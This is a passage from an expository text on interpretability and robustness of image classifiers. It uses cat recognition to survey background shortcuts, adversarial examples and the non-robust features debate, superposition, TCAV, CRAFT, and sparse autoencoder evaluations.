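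By contrast, training images of cats with taps and dogs with frisbees had little effect on how the network classified any other group. When the researchers left both groups out of training, the network still classified 98.1% of these cats and 96.6% of these dogs correctly. A training set can therefore contain many pictures that are easy to classify but do little to correct the network's reliance on surroundings.

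### Backgrounds in ordinary photographs

In all these experiments, researchers controlled the link between a cue and the label in the training set. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, instead studied classifiers trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They grouped many of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, including dog, bird, fish and carnivore. Cats have no class of their own and would come under "carnivore".

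A program cut the objects out of the test photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. One version used a background from another picture of the same class, and another used one from a random class. Both versions contain traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in classifier accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes |
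|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background with the object covered | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Replacing a background from the same class with a random one lowered accuracy by 6 points for the network trained on all of ImageNet and by about 14 points for the one trained on the nine classes. Across all the networks tested, the loss was 6 to 14 points for those trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues checked whether ImageNet's larger number of classes or images explained this difference, but found no evidence for either.

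Moving the object to another background of the same class already lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy by about 14 points. Some of this loss must come from poor cut-outs and unnatural edges, so comparing the original photographs with those on random backgrounds would exaggerate the background's role.

Classifiers can also learn a lot from backgrounds. Networks trained only on pictures without the object classified about 40% to 50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Networks trained on the original pictures seemed to need the background for about 35% of the test photographs, which they classified correctly with the original background but incorrectly with a random one.

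Researchers could make the classifier misclassify 87.5% of the objects by choosing the right background. This is a worst case, because they searched for backgrounds that would make the classifier answer with the background's class. The classifier was much less likely to misclassify an animal against a random background.

If most indoor animals in the training pictures are cats, a sofa is useful evidence of a cat. A classifier that ignores the sofa will do better on a cat in an unusual place but may do worse on an ordinary pet photograph. Training on objects with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points but lowered it on the original photographs. More accurate networks tended to use more information from backgrounds, yet they also handled misleading backgrounds better.

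Xiao and colleagues tested networks from 2020 or earlier, so these effects may differ in size in newer models trained on far more pictures. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that object recognition still declines steadily with semantic distance, a measure of how unrelated things are in meaning. It measures how well models recognise objects without their surroundings by placing cut-out objects on plain black, plain white and random noise with a photograph-like balance of broad and fine patterns. Using several backgrounds is sensible because no single one is neutral for every object; a black cat, for example, would almost disappear against black.

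### Searching for cues that nobody suspected

Experiments with fur and backgrounds can test only the cues researchers think of. Automatic searches start from a trained classifier and look for features that might not belong to the object. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) used online workers to help separate core features, such as a cat's whiskers, from spurious ones, such as a cushion. It marked both kinds in part of ImageNet's training set.

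Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched ImageNet for spurious features using a form of principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They visualised the resulting combinations of neurons to identify these features, then checked whether a feature alone could make the classifier choose a class. For a cat class, this would mean finding photographs of an empty cat basket that the classifier labels "Persian cat".

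If a classifier labels a picture of a basket "Persian cat" when no cat is visible, the basket is enough to produce that label, but the classifier might still recognise almost every Persian cat without a basket. Neuhaus and colleagues collected pictures that contain a feature like this but not the labelled object into a test set, Spurious ImageNet, which can be used to measure how much any ImageNet classifier relies on the features they found. They also developed a correction, SpuFix, that reduces this reliance without retraining the classifier.

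*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) starts from a classifier's mistakes. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another network, usually CLIP, computes from each picture. For cats, the method works as follows:

1. Sort labelled photographs of cats into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong.
2. Compute the CLIP embedding of each photograph.
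3. Use a support-vector machine to find the boundary that best separates the two groups of embeddings.
4. Take the direction that runs straight across this boundary, from correct answers towards mistakes.
5. Find the captions and photographs that lie furthest along this direction.

Suppose an embedding describes each image with only two numbers, the first for how outdoor the scene looks and the second for how dark the cat is. The classifier recognises cats at (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7) but misses cats at (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). The boundary between recognised and missed cats lies where the first number is 0.5, so the direction towards mistakes leads to scenes that look more outdoor, and the cat's darkness has no effect. The numbers in a real embedding aren't labelled this way, but CLIP places text and pictures in the same space, so the program can compare the direction with captions such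 as "a cat on grass".

The embedding needs to come from a different network than the classifier. A classifier that has fitted its training data perfectly labels even the rare kinds of training picture correctly, though it does badly on those kinds in new photographs. If the method uses the classifier's own last hidden layer, it treats all the training pictures as correctly classified and can't pick out the rare ones to give them extra weight in retraining. In tests on photographs of celebrities, features from an Inception network trained on ImageNet worked only slightly worse than CLIP's.

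A caption found this way describes what the mistakes have in common, which may not be what caused them. If most of the misclassified outdoor cats are also far from the camera, the caption might be "a cat on grass" even though the classifier fails because the cats look small. Pasting the same cats onto indoor backgrounds at the same size would show whether the background or the size causes the mistakes.

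Datamodels can also reveal such groups. Ilyas and colleagues treated the 50,000 weights for each CIFAR-10 picture as its embedding, so two pictures are close together if they depend on the same training images. Within each class, the embeddings formed groups of pictures with shared visual features. The researchers also used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the embeddings varied. Pictures at one end of a direction often shared features such as pose and colours.

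To check whether these directions reflected what the networks had learned, the researchers removed the training images with the largest positive weights in a direction and retrained the networks. Margins fell for test pictures at one end of the direction and rose for those at the other, while the average over the whole test set barely changed. Training images that help a network recognise one kind of picture can therefore make it worse at recognising another.

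## Do classifiers rely on patterns that people cannot see?

Patterns in a photograph that are too faint for people to notice can decide a classifier's answer. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, pictures that a program has changed so slightly that people still see a cat, but the classifier now answers "dog". Researchers call the change a perturbation.

The usual program raises the dog score by gradient ascent but keeps the picture within a fixed distance, ε, of the original. If a step takes the picture further away, the program moves it back to that distance. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a common limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This allows a change of about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255 in each of the picture's 3,072 numbers, if the change is spread evenly.

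Such small changes can matter because a classifier adds up so many numbers. Suppose it computes the cat logit minus the dog logit as a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a larger picture, where each weight is +0.0001 or −0.0001 per brightness level. Changing every number by one level, up or down at random, typically moves the total by only about 0.04, because most of the changes cancel out. Changing every number by one level in whichever direction favours "dog" lowers the total by 15, which multiplies the odds of "dog" by more than three million.

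This arithmetic doesn't explain where the weights on faint patterns come from. They might be accidents of training, in which case a better classifier would not have them. Or the patterns might really differ between photographs of cats and dogs.

### Useful but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many of these patterns are real. Their definitions use two classes, with y = +1 for a cat and y = −1 for a dog. They scale each feature f(x) of a picture x to have mean 0 and variance 1 over all pictures.

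- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to be high for cats and low for dogs.
- It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an adversary gives every picture the worst perturbation δ within the limit, which makes y · f(x + δ) as low as possible.
- It is useful but non-robust if it passes the first test and fails the second.

In an invented example, a classifier adds two features with equal weight:

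| Feature | Average of y · f | Average after the worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Faint grain in the fur | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| Sum | 1.4 | −0.7 |

The ears and the grain of the image both help a classifier recognise cats in ordinary photographs. A perturbation too small to change the ears much can reverse the grain, and the combined evidence then favours the wrong animal. A classifier that used only the ears would still classify typical photographs correctly.

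Ordinary training doesn't favour features that people recognise, such as ears. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

If perturbations contain real information about classes, a network should be able to learn from the perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this as follows:

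1. Train a ResNet-50 on ordinary labelled pictures.
2. Choose a new class for each training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one on the list.
3. Perturb the picture slightly until the network assigns it to the new class.
4. Replace the picture's label with the new class.
5. Train a new network on these pictures and labels, then test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

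On CIFAR-10, the fixed rule relabels "bird" as "cat" and "cat" as "deer". Every training picture labelled "cat" therefore shows a bird with a faint perturbation towards "cat", and the whole training set looks mislabelled to a person.

The second collection, Restricted ImageNet, sorts some of ImageNet's classes into nine groups of animals, one of which consists of the five domestic-cat classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
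|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new labels by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network trained by the fixed rule had never seen a cat labelled "cat", but it classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

This network could have learned either of two rules. One uses the visible animal, and labels birds "cat" and ordinary cats "deer". The other uses the faint patterns, and labels ordinary cats "cat". On the CIFAR-10 test pictures, 43.7% of the network's answers were correct, which fits the faint patterns, and 16.2% followed the visible rule. So the network relied on the faint patterns more often, even though the visible animals also predicted the training labels.

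Neither collection's figures show how well the network did on cats, which make up only 5 of the 203 original classes in Restricted ImageNet.

### Leaks and bugs

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several comments on this experiment, together with replies from the original team. One comment raised the possibility that the perturbations contained visible features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can shift it by 0.1. Because the new labels are random, the feature is unrelated to them at first. But the program then shifts it by 0.1 towards "cat" in every picture relabelled "cat", and towards "dog" in the others. The feature now weakly predicts the new label, so a network could learn to use it.

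*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) estimated that such leaks could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy obtained with random labels. The fixed rule guards against this. If the rule swaps cats and dogs, the feature is still about 0.9 in a picture of a cat relabelled "dog", so a network that relied on the feature would get ordinary cats wrong. Leaks therefore can't explain the success of the fixed rule, as *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) points out.

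Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was merely copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues agree that it copies features, but reply that the copied features would help it classify ordinary pictures only if they were useful there.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that other perturbations contain no such features. Nakkiran trained eleven ResNet-18 networks and searched for perturbations that would make one of them choose the new class while the other ten kept the correct one. He then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with the fixed rule.

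| | Standard perturbations | Nakkiran's perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the network under attack | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fool a newly trained network in the same way | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy after training on the relabelled pictures | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Answers that follow the visible rule instead | 27.3% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations exploited quirks of a single network. A new network learned nothing from them about ordinary cats. It followed the visible rule instead, so it scored below the 10% expected from guessing.

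The standard perturbations also gave a weaker result here than in the original experiment, although Nakkiran allowed larger changes. When he limited how much each number could change, instead of limiting the total distance, 40.4% of the new network's answers followed the visible rule and 23.7% were correct. Whether a network follows faint patterns or visible ones therefore depends on how the program makes the perturbations.

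Nakkiran also built a dataset whose pictures contain no fragile patterns. Each picture was almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can separate black from white even after very large changes to the pixels. But a ResNet-18 trained until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost all test pictures when pixel values shifted by 0.01. It had still been robust after one pass through the training pictures.

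Engstrom and colleagues agree that adversarial examples can arise from such bugs and say that they never claimed otherwise. They argue that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because some adversarial examples exploit features that work on ordinary pictures. They also see support in Nakkiran's finding that the perturbations that failed to fool other networks also taught a new network nothing. This fits an earlier comparison of five network designs by Ilyas and colleagues, in which the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from the relabelled pictures.

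### Training a classifier to resist perturbations

The relabelling experiment shows that faint patterns are enough to classify many pictures. It doesn't show how much accuracy a network would lose without them. Adversarial training gives some idea, because it penalises features that a small perturbation can reverse. At each step, a program first finds a perturbation that raises the loss as much as possible, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed picture:

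loss = average over training pictures of max L(x + δ, y), with δ within the limit

Ilyas and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Ordinary pictures | Perturbed by up to 0.25 | Perturbed by up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The resistant network misclassified 9.17% of ordinary pictures, nearly double the ordinary network's 4.75%. These are 2019 figures for one architecture. They suggest that visible features are enough to classify most CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and that faint ones help with the last few per cent. But they don't show how much the ordinary network relies on faint patterns. It may rely on them much more than it has to, just as a classifier may rely on fur more than shape although either would be enough.

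Adversarial training also changes what gradient ascent produces when it alters a picture to raise the network's cat score. In the invented example above, the training would push the weight on the grain towards zero. Gradient ascent could then raise the score only by changing the ears, so it would produce something that people recognise as part of a cat.

Experiments on matching a network's activations support the idea that classifiers rely on patterns people cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise and changed the pixels until the activations in the network's last hidden layer resembled those for a real photograph. The result looked like the photograph when the network was adversarially trained, but not when it was an ordinary network, even though the activations were similar to those for the photograph. An ordinary network can therefore respond to a picture much as it does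 to a photograph of a cat, even if the picture doesn't show a cat.

This also explains why some of the counterfactual methods described earlier use a second, robust classifier to guide their changes. Ilyas and colleagues add that the restrictions researchers use in feature visualisation can hide patterns that an ordinary network relies on.

### Are the faint patterns properties of cats?

A network trained with labels can learn anything that predicts them, including a pattern that would be useless for any other purpose. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, therefore tested whether the faint patterns also help networks trained in other ways. They used four kinds of training:

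- ordinary training with labels
- contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture
- filling in hidden patches of a picture
- removing noise from a picture, as diffusion models do

The last three need no labels. The researchers used the activation-matching method to make two training sets, this time starting from different photographs. One set contained features from an adversarially trained network and the other from an ordinary one. They trained a network on each set, fitted a simple classifier to its activations and measured the accuracy. They then divided this by the accuracy that the same method reached with ordinary pictures, so a score of 1 means the two accuracies were equal.

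On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored at least 0.791 with every kind of training, while the lowest score for the non-robust features was 0.307. On Tiny ImageNet, the lowest scores were 0.672 for the robust features and 0.134 for the non-robust features, although the table lists a lower score of 0.074 for non-robust features with contrastive learning. The non-robust features still reached 0.645 there when training used labels.

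Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from networks trained in the other three ways, since the comparison might seem unfair when the features came only from networks trained with labels. On CIFAR-10, features from contrastive learning gave 60.0% accuracy when the new network also used contrastive learning, but at most 18.7% when it used another method. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a kind of training.

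They didn't repeat the relabelling experiment, so their result doesn't contradict its accuracies. A cat classifier normally trains with labels, so it can still use a shortcut that predicts labels on new photographs. But their result weakens the idea that the faint patterns are part of what cats look like, as ears are, and would help any system that learns from pictures.

Li and colleagues also questioned whether training on robust features makes a classifier robust. Ilyas and colleagues had found that ordinary training on pictures rebuilt from a robust network produced a fairly robust classifier, with 48.2% accuracy under perturbations of up to 0.25. Li and colleagues used a stronger attack and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 4 levels out of 255. Under this attack, the classifier they trained with labels on such a set was only about 12% accurate, and classifiers trained on robust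 features in other ways did worse. Changing the pictures without changing the training method therefore gave little protection.

### Interference between features

Another possible explanation is superposition, in which features share neurons, so activating one slightly activates the others. Suppose the direction for a dog's snout overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. A perturbation that raises each of those features by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the snout activation, although the picture contains no snout. Ordinary photographs would rarely activate so many of those features at once.

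*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small artificial networks became easier to fool as they represented more features per neuron, but expressed caution about extending this to networks in practical use. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explored the idea further using toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 neurons. Making each feature rarer in the training data increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to fool as superposition increased. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

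They then looked for the same link in ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet. No one can measure superposition directly in such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders. The more resistant a network was to perturbations, the more accurately the autoencoders could reconstruct its activations, which suggests less superposition. Adversarial pictures also activated more features than ordinary ones. In the last stage, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, but a simpler one-step attack barely changed it.

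Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that these measures are indirect and that they had no way to change superposition in a ResNet-18 to test the effect on its robustness. Their toy results also show that the amount of superposition doesn't fully explain robustness, because adversarially trained networks were often more robust than that amount would predict.

An explanation based on superposition also has to account for the relabelling experiment. If a perturbation towards "cat" only exploited accidental overlaps inside the first network, it is hard to see why a second network would learn anything about real cats from it. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbation contains a mixture of features that are useful in themselves, but they didn't repeat the experiment to test this.

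Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that networks trained on similar data can end up with similar overlaps, because features that occur together in the data tend to take up particular arrangements. In their artificial tasks, the share of attacks that also worked on another network rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' arrangements became more alike. They also found the predicted structure in attacks on vision transformers trained on small pictures, including CIFAR-10, after adding a narrow layer that forced the classes to share neurons.

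Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary, and that it complements the explanation based on training data. For example, a faint pattern may be more common in photographs of cats, while overlaps inside the network make it affect the score much more than its usefulness would justify.

### Do people respond to the same patterns?

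Researchers call adversarial perturbations imperceptible because they don't change people's answers about what a picture shows. People might still be slightly sensitive to them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, using perturbations that fooled many different networks, since these seemed most likely to affect human vision too. They also adapted the networks to imitate the first stages of processing in the human eye and brain. The perturbations influenced how people classified pictures when their time was limited.

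In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked people which of two pictures looked more like a cat. This question can reveal a preference even when neither picture shows a cat. It is more sensitive than asking what a picture shows, because almost everyone would then name the original object. People were slightly more likely to choose pictures that had been perturbed to raise a network's cat score.

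The patterns give people only a slight preference, whereas they may make a classifier confidently call an elephant a clock. This suggests that at least some of the patterns carry information for people too, but that human vision gives them much less weight.

Other experiments used more visible changes and asked people to guess the machine's answer. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* argues that people can often guess correctly. Its tests included handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels altered, and photographs in which an attack had changed about 2% of the pixels, near the border. Participants can succeed at this task without processing the picture as the machine does, by picking whichever label best fits an odd patch of colour.

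*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this kind of guessing explained much of the apparent agreement. The agreement was weak and varied widely between participants and pictures. It fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled the choice of pictures and labels, the method of generating the pictures and the network's training data. People seldom agreed with a label even when several networks confidently gave it. This is good evidence that people and networks interpret adversarial pictures differently, but it does not rule out the small shifts in preference that Veerabadran and colleagues measured with much fainter changes.

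## Can cat features be found when they are spread over many neurons?

Superposition may help explain why faint patterns can fool a classifier. It also makes the classifier's features harder to find. Suppose a network stores whiskers as a combination of 40 neurons, each of which also responds to other things. The photographs that activate each neuron most strongly would then show other things besides whiskers, and deleting one of the 40 might change little. Researchers therefore have to look for a weighted combination of neurons, called a direction. They can start from photographs of a concept they have chosen, or they can let a program search the activations for directions.

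### Starting from a named concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) took the first approach in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). The paper's best-known example tests whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". For whiskers and the class "tabby", the method would work as follows:

1. Collect photographs that show whiskers and a set of random photographs.
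2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction that runs straight across its boundary, towards the whisker photographs, is the concept vector v.
4. For each of a set of tabby photographs, calculate how fast the tabby logit rises as the activations move along v.
5. Count the photographs for which it rises.

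The last two steps use these formulas:

S(x) = ∇logit(tabby) · v

TCAV score = (number of tabby photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of tabby photographs)

The gradient ∇logit lists how fast the tabby logit rises with each neuron in the layer. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the whisker direction v is (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with a gradient of (0.5, 0.1) gives S = 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38, so moving towards whiskers raises the tabby logit. A photograph with a gradient of (0.2, −0.4) gives S = 0.12 − 0.32 = −0.20, so the same move lowers it. If S is positive for 80 of 100 tabby photographs, the score is 0.8.

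A linear classifier will find some direction that separates even two sets of random photographs. TCAV therefore repeats the training with many random sets and keeps a concept only if its scores are consistent.

The TCAV score measures how often the logit rises, not by how much, so a direction that raised the tabby logit by a negligible amount in every photograph would score 1. Photographs of whiskers also contain noses and eyes, so the direction v may mix all three. TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of.

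### Splitting activations into parts

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) takes its concepts from the network instead. A program cuts small crops out of photographs that the classifier assigns to one class, such as "Persian cat", and runs them through the network. It writes the activations of each crop as a row of a table, A. It then searches for two smaller tables, without negative numbers, whose product comes close to A:

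A ≈ U · W

Each row of W describes one part as a pattern of activations, and each row of U gives the amount of every part in one crop. In this invented example, the two parts are (4, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3):

| Crop | Activations of three neurons | Amount of part 1 | Amount of part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 4, 2, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fur | 0, 1, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Ear and fur | 4, 3, 3 | 1 | 1 |

The second neuron responds to both ears and fur, but the factorisation divides its activation between them. The factorisation uses no negative numbers, so it can only add parts together and can't describe an ear as a whole face minus everything else.

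People name a part by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. To estimate how much the part matters, the program varies the amounts in U, rebuilds the activations, passes them through the remaining layers and measures how much the class score changes. If a part seems to mix several things, the program can factorise its crops again in an earlier layer. The researcher has to choose the number of parts. The method also analyses one class at a time, so an "ear" found for Persians may not match an "ear" found for Siamese cats.

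### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns one large set of directions for all classes. For each list of activations x, its encoder computes a code z, which gives the strength of every feature. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from the code:

z = ReLU(E · (x − b) + c)

x̂ = D · z + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|zᵢ|

Training adjusts the weights E and D and the constants b and c. Each column of D is one feature's direction, usually fixed at length 1, and together the columns form the dictionary. The first term of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding x. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so training favours using only a few features for each picture. Many recent versions replace this penalty with Top-k, which keeps only the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

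The dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has neurons. For example, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) trained a dictionary of 8,192 features for a layer with 768 neurons.

This can separate the meanings of a neuron such as unit 55 in mixed4e, which responds to both cat faces and car fronts. In a small hypothetical example, neuron A responds to both, B only to cat faces and C only to car fronts. The dictionary contains a cat direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a car direction, (0.6, 0, 0.8). The encoder's weights are (0.6, 0.8, −0.45) for the cat feature and (0.6, −0.45, 0.8) for the car feature, and all constants are zero.

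| Picture | Neurons A, B, C | Cat feature | Car feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | 3, 4, 0 | 1.8 + 3.2 − 0 = 5 | 1.8 − 1.8 + 0 = 0 |
| Car front | 3, 0, 4 | 1.8 + 0 − 1.8 = 0 | 1.8 − 0 + 3.2 = 5 |
| Both | 6, 4, 4 | 3.6 + 3.2 − 1.8 = 5 | 3.6 − 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 |

Neuron A gives 3 for both the cat's face and the car, whereas each feature responds to only one of them. The decoder also rebuilds the activations exactly. For the cat's face, 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) is (3, 4, 0). Using the three neurons as features would rebuild these activations just as well, but the strengths would add up to 3 + 4 = 7 instead of 5. The penalty is therefore lower for the separate cat and car directions.

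The same penalty can also merge features that appear together. If cat faces and car fronts always appeared together, a single direction pointing at (6, 4, 4) could represent both with a strength of about 8.2, less than the total of 10 for two separate features. Whiskers and a cat's nose nearly always do appear together, so training a sparse autoencoder does little to separate them, however good its reconstructions are.

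### What the searches have found

Sparse autoencoders have produced recognisable features in several kinds of vision network. In the early layers of InceptionV1, Gorton found curve detectors that were missing from the known family of curve neurons. Stevens and colleagues (2025) applied the method to vision transformers and stressed that a convincing set of images that most strongly activate a feature isn't enough without a controlled intervention on that feature. Pach and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together. They introduced a Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar the images that strongly activate a feature are to one another.

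*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) applies this score to three networks, including a vision transformer trained on class labels. That transformer's features scored 0.35 on average with 32 features active per ImageNet photograph, but only 0.16 with 128 active. Adding a penalty on features that respond to a picture but fall outside the strongest 32 raised the score from 0.35 to 0.47 without making the reconstructions worse.

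They also checked how far each feature kept to one ImageNet class. For the average feature in the same transformer, the most common class made up 24% of the photographs that activated it, or 38% with the new penalty. Higher figures aren't always better for finding cat features. A whisker detector that was active equally often for all five domestic-cat classes, and for nothing else, would be very useful but score only 20%.

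Few cat features have been published. One example comes from *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026), which trained a sparse autoencoder using class labels. Each feature in its dictionary can be linked to only a limited number of classes. Training rewards the autoencoder when the features active for a photograph are linked to that photograph's class. The paper applied this method to individual patches in DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, and gave every patch the label of its whole photograph.

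The example photograph shows a Siamese cat and an American Staffordshire terrier. Two features linked to the label "Siamese cat" were active on the cat rather than the dog. The feature with a budget of one class picked out the cat more sharply than the one with a budget of eight. This result is impressive because the autoencoder had no outlines of the animals to learn from, but it comes from a single photograph. The features could be responding to the cat's dark face, pale fur or ears, and training had explicitly pushed them to follow the label.

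### Removing a feature from the network

A feature's direction in the network's activations can separate Siamese cats from terriers without affecting the classifier's answer. To test whether the feature affects the answer, researchers set its strength to zero, use the decoder to rebuild the activations and let the network finish its calculation.

Sharma designed such a test for a ConvNeXt that identified 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The autoencoder worked on the 7 by 7 grid of positions in the last layer before the network averages over them. Sharma picked eight features that seemed to respond to landing gear, cockpits, rows of windows and other structures. For each of the 50 image patches that activated a feature most, Sharma removed the feature either at that patch or at all 49 positions, then measured the logit of the correct class, its lead over the next class and whether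 the network's answer changed.

An autoencoder never rebuilds activations perfectly, and its errors might lower the logit even when no feature is removed. Suppose a cat classifier gives a photograph a tabby logit of 10. After rebuilding with all features, the logit is 9.5. Without the whisker feature it is 7.5, and without a random feature it is 9.4. The effect of removing the whisker feature is therefore a drop of 2.0 from 9.5, not 2.5 from 10, and this is unusually large compared with the drop of 0.1 for the random feature. Sharma's design includes both comparisons, and also compares blurring the part of the photograph where the feature is active with blurring a random part.

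Sharma concludes that the autoencoder revealed features relevant to the classes, but that some combined a part with its surroundings or responded to several things. One feature responded only on the Boeing 737, mostly to rear landing gear and sometimes to engines. The information behind an answer was often spread over several features and positions. Sharma chose the eight features partly because they were easy to interpret, so they don't show how well a typical feature would do.

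Stępień and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect each of 50 randomly chosen classes. They then edited CLIP's output for ImageNet photographs to remove the features most closely tied to one class, and measured how much more this harmed that class's classifier than the others. The table compares an ordinary autoencoder, trained with the penalty described above, with their recommended version of ClasSAE.

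| Features removed | Ordinary autoencoder | ClasSAE |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.428 | 0.064 |
| 200 | 0.465 | 0.479 |
| 600 | 0.432 | 0.517 |

The ordinary autoencoder concentrated much of the information about a class in 20 features, while ClasSAE spread it over hundreds. So the number of features that represent a Siamese cat depends on the autoencoder, even for the same network. Stępień and colleagues also trained the small classifiers themselves, so the scores don't show how an existing classifier recognises cats.

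### Checking features against labels and edited photographs

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the few images that activate it most. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) instead compared features with human labels. They used labels for 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped breast, and for the 80 kinds of object, including cats, in the COCO collection of everyday photographs. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on CLIP and DINOv2, with between 128 and 4,096 features.

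They scored the match between a feature and a label by F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the label "cat", P is the share of the feature's activating photographs that contain a cat, and R is the share of cat photographs that activate the feature. Suppose there are 100 cat photographs. Feature 1 is active for 50 of them and nothing else, so P is 1, R is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Feature 2 is active for 40 of the other cats and 10 dogs. Together the two features are active for 100 photographs, 90 of which show cats, so P, R and F1 are all 0.90 for the pair.

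Klotz and colleagues therefore used a program to combine up to three features for each label, choosing each new one to cover photographs that the previous ones had missed. These combinations consistently matched labels better than single features did. Linear classifiers similar to TCAV's, trained on the labels, still did better than every autoencoder, so the networks contained information about the attributes that the autoencoders had not isolated.

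Large dictionaries have an unfair advantage in such a comparison because, with more features to choose from, some will match a label by chance. The match improved with dictionary size even for autoencoders with random weights. Klotz and colleagues subtracted this chance score from their results.

Klotz and colleagues also used untrained autoencoders to check other measures of interpretability. The Monosemanticity Score, averaged over all features, barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones or from random activations. They acknowledge that this score was not meant for evaluating whole dictionaries, but their finding still makes small improvements in the average, such as some of those Jacquier and colleagues report, harder to interpret.

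A feature's match with a label is only a correlation. If most cats in the collection are on sofas, a sofa feature will match the label "cat" fairly well. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to edit photographs. They kept 2,534 pairs in which one kind of object had disappeared from a COCO scene and 2,933 in which one attribute of a bird had changed. They checked every COCO pair by eye, and estimate that about 10% of the bird pairs they didn't check contain errors.

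For COCO, the score is the share of pairs in which the matched features become inactive after the object is removed, minus the share in which they become active. If removing the cat deactivates its features in 60 of 100 pairs and activates them in 5, the score is 0.55. Autoencoders with random weights scored close to zero. Features matched to things that had not changed still switched on or off in about 12% of cases for COCO and 21% for birds. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but they mean that the features don't respond only to the things they are matched to.

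Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. On the bird pictures, Top-k autoencoders trained on CLIP matched the labels better as they grew to 2,048 features, but their response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. One feature matched to "sports ball" shows how this can happen. Its top four photographs all came from tennis, but one contained no visible ball. A "cat" feature that depended on the setting in this way would stay active on the empty sofa. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

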